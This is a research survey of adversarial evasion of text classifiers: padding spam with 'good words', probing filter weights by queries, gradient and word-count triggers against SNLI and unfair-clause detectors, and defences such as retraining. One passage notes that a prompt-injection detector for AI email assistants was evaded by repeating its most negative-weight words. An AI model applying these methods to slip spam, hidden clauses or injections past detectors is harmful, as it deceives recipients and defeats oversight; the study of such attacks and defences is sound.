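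The most frequent words work poorly because they are also common in spam, so the logarithm of the ratio is close to zero. Against naive Bayes, a word from the Reuters ratio list moved the score about twelve times as far as a word from the Reuters frequency list.

The Reuters ratio list was the best against naive Bayes, needing 112 words, but the worst against maximum entropy, needing 735. The USENET list was the best against maximum entropy and the worst against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek don't explain this. One likely reason is that the USENET list contains only very common words, while the Reuters list can include rare ones. Naive Bayes gives a rare word its full log ratio, but the maximum entropy filter's penalty on large weights keeps the weights of rare words near zero. That filter also adjusts each weight for the other words in the message, as in the linear theory above, so single-word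 frequencies predict its weights less well. An attacker who didn't know which filter was in use could pick a list that works moderately well on both, such as the spoken English list, which needed 159 words against naive Bayes and 256 against maximum entropy.

Both filters served all users, because each user had labelled too few messages to train a personal one. A personal filter might be harder to attack, though the Hotmail experiment didn't test this. Graham-Cumming cites a 2002 argument by Paul Graham, who popularized Bayesian spam filtering. Graham argued that the best signs of legitimate mail are the names of the recipient's friends and family and the terms the recipient uses at work, which spammers can't know.

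### Adding words to real messages

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, ran altered messages through two working filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They took one very short spam message, an advertisement for spyware removal, and made 1,000 variants for each number of added words. They drew the words from either a dictionary or a list of common English words without the "spammy" ones.

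CRM114 caught every variant. The common words even tended to raise its spam score, perhaps because they formed sequences that it associated with spam. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 100 common words added, it labeled 943 of the 1,000 messages legitimate and the other 57 unsure. With 100 dictionary words, it labeled none legitimate but 978 unsure. Adding 400 dictionary words got 858 messages through.

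That last result contradicts the other tests of random words. Wittel and Wu suggest that the training data or the way the filters compute scores may explain the difference. They had trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, and any dictionary word that occurred only in the legitimate ones would have helped the attacker. Graham-Cumming adds that critics objected to the minimal headers on the test messages, since most filters rely heavily on header information. With a fuller header, the added words would have had more evidence to outweigh. The experiment also provides little evidence about longer spam, since every variant came from the same short advertisement.

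### Finding the words with queries

An attacker with an email account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones it blocks. Lowd and Meek designed two attacks that use such queries. Both begin with a legitimate message and a spam message. The attacker turns the legitimate message into the spam message one word at a time until the filter's classification changes. The last two messages differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold.

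In the faster attack, the attacker adds dictionary words one at a time to a message that the filter only just blocks. Any word that gets the message through must have a negative weight. The slower attack also finds which of these words are strongest. The attacker adds a good word together with a word known to raise the spam score, and if the message still gets through, the good word outweighs the bad one. Repeating this with different bad words narrows the list to the best good words.

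| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ratio list, no queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Querying the filter reduces the number of words needed to get spam through by a factor of about 4 for naive Bayes and about 17 for maximum entropy. The reduction is larger for maximum entropy because a small number of words have extreme negative weights in that filter, although the average negative weight was almost the same in both. On a scale where a total of −1 gets the median blocked message through, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, so two words with weights near −0.63 would be enough. Frequency ratios don't reliably identify these words, but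 queries test the weights directly.

Lowd and Meek tried to remove the extreme weights by penalizing large weights more strongly. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. Knowing the weights also helped more than guessing against a linear detector for emails that try to hijack AI email assistants. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), padding the attacks with random legitimate emails didn't help them get past the detector, but repeating the words with the most negative weights, such as "please" and "design", did.

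Whether the queries are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails a reasonable number for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but think that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The attacker also needs a way to learn which test emails get through. In his 2004 test, Graham-Cumming used a remote image that reported back when the recipient opened the message, and after sending 10,000 messages to one user he had a small set of words that worked. Blocking remote images defeats this method, but does not stop an attacker who chooses words by their frequencies.

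### Retraining and its limits

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. They took lists of 1,000 good words found by queries and added random words from a list to each spam message until it got through or they had added 100 words. They then added half of the test messages, with the spam altered in this way, to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filter on the other half.

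Before retraining, words from the faster attack reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, and words from the slower attack reduced it by 87%. For maximum entropy, both reductions exceeded 99.7%. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as they originally had, and in most cases slightly more, whether or not the spam contained the added words. With frequent enough retraining, a spam filter can therefore keep the high accuracy of maximum entropy.

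Lowd and Meek call these results preliminary, and the test favoured the defender. The spammer kept using the same list after the filter had learned from it, and the researchers chose the extra weight that worked best on the test data. In practice, a spammer can respond to retraining with a new list, and the filter then has to be retrained again. A spammer who chooses words by frequency ratio can recompute the ratios from newer spam, in which the overused words are no longer rare.

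Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, confirmed that retraining works but stressed that it depends on attackers reusing the same words. When they added 30 or more good words to half of the training spam, those words began to count as evidence of spam. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found a similar limit in current filters for text messages. Training on altered spam protected the filters against closely related alterations, but much less against others, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. Salman and colleagues didn't test added words.

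### Scoring good and bad words separately

Adding good words to a spam email works against a linear filter because their scores offset those of the bad words. Jorgensen and colleagues designed a filter that limits this effect. It sorts the words of each email into three groups (typical of spam, neutral and typical of legitimate mail) by their frequencies in the training data. It then scores each group separately and treats the email as spam if any group looks like spam. Added good words end up in the legitimate group, where they can't offset the words in the spam group.

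They tested this on 36,674 emails, training on older messages and testing on newer ones. The attacker ranked words by frequency ratio, as before, but calculated the ratios from the whole collection, including its legitimate mail. This attacker had much better data than one using old news articles. Half of the spam in each test set received up to 500 words drawn at random from the top 1,000. The filters used only 500 features, and about 90% of the added words weren't among them.

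The remaining 10% were enough to get altered spam past naive Bayes and logistic regression. With thresholds set so that 90% of blocked messages were spam, the share of spam that naive Bayes caught fell from 98% to 50%. Since half of the spam was unaltered, this suggests that almost every altered message got through. Logistic regression fell from 99% to 57%. The filter with three groups fell only from 96% to 93%, even though it had not seen any altered messages in training.

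The three-group filter is more robust, but it catches slightly less spam than logistic regression when nobody is attacking. A version that ignored the good words and scored only the spam group was immune to the attack, but it caught far less spam, never more than 76%.

The defence also weakened against a stronger attacker. Jorgensen and colleagues gave the attacker the training set and the feature list, and added every good word on that list to every spam message. The three-group filter then caught 74% of the spam, and more than a fifth of the messages it flagged were legitimate, while logistic regression caught only 6% of the spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

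### Neural spam filters

Many newer filters use neural networks such as BERT, or its smaller version DistilBERT, which are trained on large amounts of general text and then adjusted to recognize spam. These networks process words in context, so a word has no fixed weight that a frequency ratio could estimate, but legitimate text can still mislead them.

In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) padded phishing and spam emails with text from legitimate ones, without querying the filters or selecting particular words. The table gives each filter's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of malicious emails caught with the share of flagged emails that were malicious.

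| Legitimate text as a share of the body | SpamBayes | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| 20% | 0.808 | 0.847 | 0.793 |
| 40% | 0.330 | 0.740 | 0.708 |
| 60% | 0.063 | 0.735 | 0.700 |
| 80% | 0.024 | 0.728 | 0.685 |

Because the legitimate emails didn't change, these scores imply that at 80% padding SpamBayes caught only about 1% of the malicious emails and DistilBERT about 61%. SpamBayes keeps losing accuracy as the padding grows, while the neural filters lose little after 40%. That may be partly because BERT models process only a limited length of text. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because Shang and colleagues downloaded the neural filters ready-made and didn't retrain them on their own emails.

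The length limit almost certainly matters in Tang and Li (2025), *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*. They trained a linear surrogate model, used its gradients to find influential words, and kept those that occurred only in legitimate mail. They added these words to spam and tested filters built on BERT and GPT-2. All the spam got through when the words were at the start of the message, and 27% to 47% got through when they came after the first sentence. Adding the words at the end made little difference.

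Tang and Li attribute this to the way language models use earlier text as context for what follows. But their filters received only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Eleven rare words at the start would take up most of that space and push the spam out, and words at the end of an ordinary-length email would never reach the filter. Jorgensen and colleagues had the same problem with a filter that processed only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. When they raised the limit, appended words had a much larger effect.

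Some of the words are artifacts of the dataset and would probably be useless against a filter trained on other people's mail. For one dataset, whose legitimate mail came from employees of the energy company Enron, the words included "kaminski" and "enrononline". For another, collected from a mailing list for linguists, they included "phonetic" and "grammar".

Adding a single legitimate sentence to spam has a smaller effect. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) used one neural filter's scores to choose sentences, then added them to spam sent to that filter and several others. This was a query attack on the first filter and a transfer attack on the rest. On the Enron data, the share of spam missed rose from 5% to 16% for DistilBERT and from 1% to 18% for a simple fully connected network, but only from 1% to 3% for the filter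 that had supplied the scores.

In *Evasion Attacks*, a small study of text messages, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) added a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." to spam, along with misspellings and extra spaces. None of the messages got past a DistilBERT filter. The researchers hadn't chosen the phrase from any data, so the result is more like the failure of random dictionary words than a test of choosing words by frequency ratio.

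## Text classifiers attacked with words that correlate with a label

A spam filter classifies one text at a time, and certain words count for or against a message. Single words should matter much less in natural language inference, because the answer depends on how two sentences relate. The classifier receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers have used this task to compare words picked from training data with words found through gradients on the same model.

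### Words and labels in SNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 550,000 training pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues traced artifacts in the hypotheses to the workers' shortcuts. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they added a detail that the caption didn't settle, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". To write a contradiction, they negated the caption or described something incompatible with it. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" is probably common in contradictions because many of the photos show dogs.

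The instructions may have encouraged this. In their example, the entailed sentence for the two dogs in the field was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

A simple text classifier got 67% of the SNLI labels right without seeing the premises, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the training hypotheses, all in contradictions. Newer models trained on the same data pick up the same words. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction for a model that sees only hypotheses.

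Each of these words is fairly rare. None of the five with the highest PMI for contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions. A classifier therefore needs many such cues to do well on the whole dataset, but an attacker can insert the same word into every input.

### A gradient search for trigger words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that push a model towards a chosen wrong label whatever input they are attached to. They called such a word or short sequence a *universal adversarial trigger*. For SNLI, the trigger was one word at the start of the hypothesis, and the search went like this:

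1. Put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of examples that share a label, such as entailment.
2. Choose the wrong label that the model should give, and compute the loss L for that label. A low loss now means that the attack is working.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the trigger word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, and average it over the batch.
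4. For every word in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if that word replaced the current trigger. If e is the current embedding and e′ the candidate's, the estimate is (e′ − e)ᵀ∇ₑL.
5. Run the model with each of the 40 most promising candidates, keep the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeat with another batch.

The estimate in step 4 treats the model as linear, as the fast gradient sign method does. But a linear estimate can be badly off for a change as large as swapping one word for another, so the search has to test the best candidates on the model itself.

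Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two networks, the Decomposable Attention model from 2016 and ESIM from 2017. Both used GloVe embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. They left a third network, a version of Decomposable Attention with embeddings that depend on context, out of the search and used it to test whether the attack transferred. All three classified about 85% to 87% of SNLI examples correctly.

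Adding "nobody" to the start of entailed hypotheses cut accuracy on them from 89.5% to 0.03% for ESIM and to 0.15% for Decomposable Attention, which classified 99.4% of these examples as contradictions. Accuracy on a third network fell from 90.9% to 0.5%, so the trigger transferred almost perfectly. On neutral examples with "nobody" added, the three networks had accuracies of 0.5%, 8% and 14%.

### The same attack from word counts

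Wallace and colleagues then ranked the hypothesis words by PMI with each label, adding 100 to the counts as Gururangan and colleagues had done. They put words with high PMI for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses. The table compares the effect of these words on Decomposable Attention with that of the five best words from the gradient search.

| Word before the hypothesis | How the word was found | Accuracy on entailment examples |
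|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.46% |
| championship | Gradient search | 0.06% |
| nobody | Gradient search | 0.15% |
| sad | Gradient search | 0.50% |
| scared | Gradient search | 0.74% |
| never | Gradient search | 1.07% |
| tv | PMI | 1.45% |
| no | PMI | 2.26% |
| naked | PMI | 3.77% |

Using the gradient improves the attack by at most a few percentage points, and even that estimate is too high. "Nobody" has the highest PMI for contradiction, so an attacker with only the dataset would have tried it first and reduced accuracy to 0.15%. Wallace and colleagues report the PMI of ten contradiction triggers, and all ten are at or above the 97th percentile.

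An attacker can also find these words without any data. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used ESIM's gradients to build nonsense inputs that the model assigned to one label, then ran the trigger search on those inputs instead of real examples. The best trigger against entailment was again "nobody", with "no" close behind. Singla and colleagues conclude that an attacker can mine either the dataset or a model trained on it for the same triggers.

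Their own results suggest a looser connection, though. The words in the nonsense inputs had an average PMI percentile of 68 to 71 for their labels in SNLI, while random words would average about 50. A search on a single model can also find words that work mainly on that model. Singla and colleagues found "whatsoever" by running the search on ESIM with real data. The word left ESIM with 0.6% accuracy on entailment but Decomposable Attention with 43%.

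Word counts did much worse on reading comprehension, where a model has to mark the words in a paragraph that answer a question. Wallace and colleagues inserted a false answer, surrounded by a few other words, and counted how often the model chose it. With surrounding words from the gradient search, the attack worked on 32% to 48% of questions, depending on whether they began with "why", "who", "when" or "where". They also chose surrounding words using only the data, taking words that typically occur near real answers to each type of question, such as "because" for "why". They tried 20 random combinations of the top ten and reported the best. With these words, the attack never worked on "why" questions and worked on 20% to 29% of the others, only slightly better overall than inserting the false answer alone.

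Word order is probably part of the reason. Shuffling the words of one trigger for "why" questions, found using gradients, cut its success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, and PMI computed on single words doesn't capture order. On SNLI, the attacker needed only one word and always put it in the same place.

### Why contradictions resisted

The attack had much less effect on contradiction examples than on entailment examples. The best triggers for contradiction, such as "joyously" and "talented", lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 for Decomposable Attention, while accuracy on entailment fell by almost 89 points for both models.

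Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognize entailment by how many words the two sentences share. That would be a reasonable cue in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues report that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't create overlap with premises that are all different. An attacker could increase the overlap by copying words from each premise, but the trigger would no longer be universal.

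This explains why the attack failed to change predictions from contradiction to entailment, but not why it failed to change them to neutral. Words like "championship" changed the classifier's prediction to neutral on 98% of entailment examples, while "joyously" did so on only 29% of contradictions.

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) offers an explanation for both. Contradictions already contain more words that correlate with their label. The five most correlated words have a combined frequency of 312 for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. A trigger has to outweigh any of these words already in the hypothesis, much as good words added to a spam email have to outweigh the bad ones. Verma and Agarwal didn't test this by comparing contradictions with and without these words, though that would have been fairly easy.

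### Hiding unfair contract clauses

In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on a task where an attacker has a more obvious motive. Some software warns consumers about unfair clauses in terms of service, so a company might want to word such a clause so that the software misses it. Xu and colleagues used 100 contracts from online platforms, in which legal experts had labelled each clause as fair or unfair. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 language model for legal text, on 40 of them. It detected unfair clauses with 80.1% accuracy, a figure the paper also reports as an F1 score.

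They then inserted words into unfair clauses. For the gradient search, they used the same method as Wallace and colleagues and ran it on 40 other contracts. The data-only attacks used the eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" in the training data, or the eight with the highest local mutual information (LMI), which also accounts for frequency.

| Words inserted into each unfair clause | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
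|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| Eight words with the highest PMI | about 76% |
| Eight words with the highest LMI | about 60% |
| Gradient search, three whole words | 60.8% |
| Gradient search, eight whole words | 19.7% |
| Gradient search, eight tokens, word fragments allowed | 16.9% |

The gradient-found words in the table went into the middle of the clause. They were stronger at the beginning, where eight tokens left only 12.8%. Three words from the gradient search had about the same effect as eight chosen by LMI, a far larger gap between the methods than in SNLI.

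PMI did badly because nearly 90% of the clauses in the training data are fair. A word's PMI with "fair" is ln[p(fair | w)/0.895], and since p(fair | w) can't exceed 1, PMI can't exceed ln(1/0.895), or about 0.11. Without smoothing, every word that never occurs in an unfair clause gets this maximum, whether it appears in one clause or in hundreds. A word that has nothing to do with fairness and appears in five clauses has a 57% chance of appearing only in fair ones. Rare words therefore fill the top of the list, and the eight words that Xu and colleagues used included "berlin", "android", "pc" and "unreasonable". LEGAL-BERT probably learned little about fairness from the few clauses that contain a word like "berlin".

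LMI corrects PMI's bias toward rare words by weighting PMI by frequency. Suppose one word appears in five clauses, all fair, and another appears in 1,000, of which 960 are fair. The rare word has the higher PMI, 0.11 against 0.07, but the common word's LMI is about 120 times as high. The eight words with the highest LMI were "information", "payment", "must", "provide", "person", "license", "rights" and "please". These words appeared often enough for the model to learn from them, and they probably reflect the usual topics of fair clauses.

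Frequency weighting doesn't always improve the ranking, as the fact-checking data showed. For contradictions in SNLI, Román Jaimes found that LMI ranked "in the" first among word pairs, although only 42% of its uses were in contradictions. He preferred to multiply PMI by the logarithm of the count, which ranked "nobody is" first. SNLI's three labels are equally common, so PMI can reach ln 3, or about 1.1, which is ten times the limit for "fair". This wider range makes it much easier to distinguish strong cues from weak ones. Wallace and colleagues' smoothing had also already moved the rarest words down the list.

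The gradient search found words that neither measure would be likely to pick. Its triggers contain a lot of courtroom language, such as "witness should testify" and "admissible in evidence". Terms of service seldom discuss witnesses, so these words probably appeared too rarely in the training contracts, if at all, to compute a correlation. LEGAL-BERT was trained on a much larger body of legal text before it was trained on the contracts, and an attacker can't detect the effects of that earlier training by counting words in the contracts.

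Xu and colleagues also asked 19 people, recruited from their own contacts, to spot the altered sentence among four. The participants were better and faster at finding gradient triggers when the search could use word fragments and special symbols, which looked like spelling mistakes. They found triggers containing these more than 90% of the time. At least in this small sample, the LMI words were harder to notice than triggers with fragments but easier to notice than whole-word gradient triggers of the same length, which were also much more effective.

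### What a random word does

Neither experiment included a control that inserted random words. If almost any inserted word sharply lowers a model's accuracy, the success of "tv" is weak evidence that choosing words by PMI helps.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like this problem. One of its baselines on SNLI is a "random" attack, whose words did nearly as well as the gradient search. "Sisters" cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91% to 0.6%, and "zombie" cut it to 0.2%.

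However, Arockiaraj and colleagues chose these words by sampling candidates from the vocabulary, running the model with each of them and selecting by the loss. This was a query attack that guessed its candidates instead of using gradients to propose them. The selection is obvious in their experiments on film reviews, where the "random" trigger for turning positive reviews negative was "pointless sooooo lifeless". They don't say how many words they sampled, so we can't tell from the result for "sisters" whether one word in ten is that harmful or one in a thousand.

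The selected words also seem to be related to the labels. The "random" word for turning neutral examples into contradictions was "no", which Wallace and colleagues had picked by PMI. In their rankings, "zombies" is above the 98th percentile for contradiction, and "brothers" and "siblings" are above the 99th for neutral. The baseline shows that an attacker who can query the model doesn't need gradients to find a good word, but it can't show that a word's correlation with the label is irrelevant.

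A word that people picked by hand is more informative. To push entailment examples towards neutral, Arockiaraj and colleagues tried at most two words and kept the better one, "spaghetti". It cut accuracy from 91% to 19.6%, a large effect after so little searching, though accuracy remained far from zero.

As a proper control, Verma and Agarwal drew words at random from the SNLI vocabulary, such as "diners", "road" and "mass", without selecting them by their effect. Their target was ELECTRA-small, a compact language model from 2020. They took their gradient triggers from a different model, ESIM, so the gradient attack relied on those triggers transferring to ELECTRA-small.

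| Word before the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Random | 71.2% | 84.0% | 91.6% |
| Gradient search on ESIM | 25.8% | 25.8% | 83.6% |

On entailment examples, a random word did about 30% as much damage as a gradient-found one. Models can learn to react this way from SNLI's labels, which, as Román Jaimes explains, treat a caption as a full description of the photo, so anything important that the caption doesn't mention is presumed absent. For example, a hypothesis that mentions diners isn't entailed by a caption that doesn't mention them. Most of the examples that changed label under random words became neutral, which fits this explanation.

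Some of the effect of "tv" and "naked" on entailment examples may therefore arise because the captions don't mention them, and would occur whatever their PMI. But the effect of adding random words can't easily explain all of it. For average accuracy to stay at 71%, at most about 22% of Verma and Agarwal's random words could have cut accuracy below 4%, even if the rest did no harm. All three words that Wallace and colleagues reported cut accuracy that far. The comparison is rough, since ELECTRA-small may be more robust than Decomposable Attention, and Wallace and colleagues don't explain why they reported these three words.

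Neutral examples provide better evidence that a word's correlation with the label matters, and not just the presence of a stray word. Adding random words lowered accuracy on these examples by less than 3 points, presumably because a neutral hypothesis stays neutral when it mentions one more thing that the premise doesn't. "Nobody" and "sleeping", both near the top of the PMI ranking for contradiction, lowered it by 54 to 84 points on the three networks that Wallace and colleagues tested. They found these words using gradients, but an attacker counting words would have found them too.

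Some of these changed predictions may not be mistakes. Adding "no" or "nobody" to the start of a sentence arguably changes its meaning, and perhaps its true label. The result is usually ungrammatical, so it may not have a correct label at all. Adding "tv" is less likely to change the true label, because it doesn't negate anything.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem by adding phrases that are always true and so can't change the label. They tested six models on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by 10 to 27 percentage points. Adding "and false is not true", which contains a word typical of contradictions, lowered it by another 3 to 10 points. Most of the drop thus came from adding any odd phrase, and less of it from the negation.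 However, these figures may understate the negation's effect on examples that aren't contradictions, because they average over all three labels, and a word that pushes models towards contradiction helps on examples that are contradictions.

The unfair-clause experiment also lacks a random control, but the PMI words come close to one. They were eight rare words with little real connection to fairness, and they lowered the model's score by only about 4 points. Interrupting a clause with eight words evidently did little harm by itself, so most of the 20-point loss from the LMI words probably came from which words were inserted.

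### The age of the models, and retraining

Arockiaraj and colleagues don't name the model they attacked in their SNLI tests, but it is almost certainly ESIM, a 2017 network older than the paper's date suggests. They built on Wallace and colleagues' code, and the model's accuracies of 91%, 88% and 80% on the three labels closely match those that Singla and colleagues report for ESIM. The newest targets in any of these experiments, LEGAL-BERT and ELECTRA-small, date from 2020. All of the models learned the task from the dataset whose words the attacker counted. None of the experiments tested a large general-purpose language model that answers inference questions without training on SNLI, which would be less likely to share SNLI's associations.

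A little extra training was enough to stop the attack even on ELECTRA-small. Verma and Agarwal trained it further on 6,000 SNLI examples, half of them with trigger words added so that the words no longer predicted the label. Its accuracy on examples with triggers rose from 26% to 90% for entailment and from 26% to 88% for neutral, while its accuracy on unaltered examples fell by less than 2 points. An attacker counting words in the public dataset would still choose "nobody", but adding it would now have almost no effect on the model.

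That test used the triggers the model had just been trained to ignore. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran a harder test on a sentiment classifier, searching for new triggers after each of 100 rounds of retraining. Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%, still well below the 84% the retrained model achieved on ordinary reviews.

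## Which correlations in a dataset a trained model relies on

Some words that correlate with a label, such as "nobody" in SNLI, fool a trained model, while others, such as the high-PMI words in the contract clauses, have very little effect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this more systematically in *UNMASK*. They found ten patterns that correlate with a label in the inference dataset MultiNLI, trained two models on it, and checked whether each model's predictions changed when a pattern disappeared.

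### From a pattern in the data to a test on the model

The first part of the method uses only data. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that recur but have no logical bearing on the answer. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One pattern, for example, is whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 of the 625 proposals.

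UNMASK then ran the code on all 5,000 examples. It kept a pattern only if its association with a label was significant in two separate parts of the data, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It corrected for the number of tests, since some patterns would pass by chance. It ranked the remaining patterns by a mix of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and took the top ten. A rerun with an open-weight model instead of GPT-4o produced eight of the same ten patterns. It took about half an hour and cost about $3, so almost any attacker could do this part.

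The second part requires the trained model. GPT-4o made small changes to examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labeled the edited examples without being given the intended label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted edits and found the label intact in 45. Ravuru and Srivastava compared the probability the classifier gave the pattern's label before and after each edit. They counted the classifier as relying on the pattern if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level.

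### Ten patterns and two models

The two models were BERT and RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but had more pretraining on general text. The researchers trained each model with three different random seeds and reached the same conclusions every time.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Average drop (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
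| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 38.7% | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.1 | 26.2% | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
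| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 6.4% | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is", "there" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 2.0% | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6% | 10.1 | Yes | No |
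| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | 7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a pattern. The pattern with the highest ratio failed the test on both models, and the largest drop came from a pattern with a ratio of only 3.5. Frequency looks like a slightly better guide, since the three word-overlap patterns are common and had the largest drops. But among the six contradiction patterns, the common ones didn't have noticeably larger drops than the rare ones.

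For BERT, at least, the top-ranked pattern's failure doesn't settle whether the model relies on it. Its average drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drops for two patterns that passed. It failed because the researchers had only 27 edited pairs, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.11). Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test was underpowered, but they take the small standardized effect, 0.32, as a sign that BERT ignores the pattern. By the same calculation, negation in the hypothesis has an even smaller effect, 0.28, and it passed easily because it had 421 pairs. About 70 pairs would have been enough for an effect of 0.32 to pass.

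The difference between the models is better supported. On the same edited sentences, RoBERTa's average drop was below 3 points for three patterns that BERT relied on. One of these, a hypothesis containing "no" or "none", is a special case of negation, which RoBERTa does rely on. Removing this narrower pattern had almost no average effect on RoBERTa, so its reaction to negation must come mostly from other words or contexts. An attacker who knew only that RoBERTa relies on negation could therefore pick the wrong word.

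These results also suggest how far an attacker can trust a surrogate. An attacker who tested the ten patterns on BERT would find nine that work, and six of those also work on RoBERTa. An attacker who tested them on RoBERTa would find six, all of which also work on BERT.

Two models can rely on the same cue to very different degrees. HANS, a test set from 2019, contains hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but don't follow from it, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" after "The lawyer thanked the judge". On these pairs, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 10 points across three random seeds, so models with the same architecture and training data can also differ.

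RoBERTa is sometimes no more robust than BERT. On a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models relied on all ten patterns that UNMASK found, which included mentions of race and religion. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst combination of identity group and label was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%.

### Removing a cue and adding one

UNMASK removes cues, but an attacker often adds them. The examples UNMASK edited already had the label that the cue is correlated with. For a cue correlated with contradiction, they were real contradictions, and other words in such examples usually support the same label, so a model can remain confident after losing one cue.

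Suppose a classifier adds up evidence in log-odds, as logistic regression does, and "never" contributes 1.5 towards contradiction. In a real contradiction with total log-odds of 5, removing the word lowers the probability of contradiction from 99.3% to 97.1%. The drop is below the 3-point threshold, so UNMASK would report that the model doesn't rely on the word. But adding "never" to a sentence with total log-odds of −1 raises the probability from 27% to 62% and changes the answer.

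Before making any edits, UNMASK ran a test closer to the attacker's situation. It took examples that contained a pattern but had a different correct label, and checked whether the model wrongly predicted the pattern's label more often than usual. All ten patterns passed on both models, including the one with an odds ratio of 10. Other features of those examples may have misled the model, so the result doesn't prove that adding the pattern would work, but it is a reason not to discard the pattern.

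The same problem affects the sentiment results. UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two film review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, with average odds ratios of about 5. Most were lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Only five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. The average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a review expresses its sentiment through such words, so they aren't a shortcut. That seems right, but BERT may still use them. An edit that keeps a review negative has to leave other negative wording in place, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so losing one word has little effect. Adding such words can have a large effect, as with Arockiaraj and colleagues' trigger "pointless sooooo lifeless", though that arguably changes what the review says.

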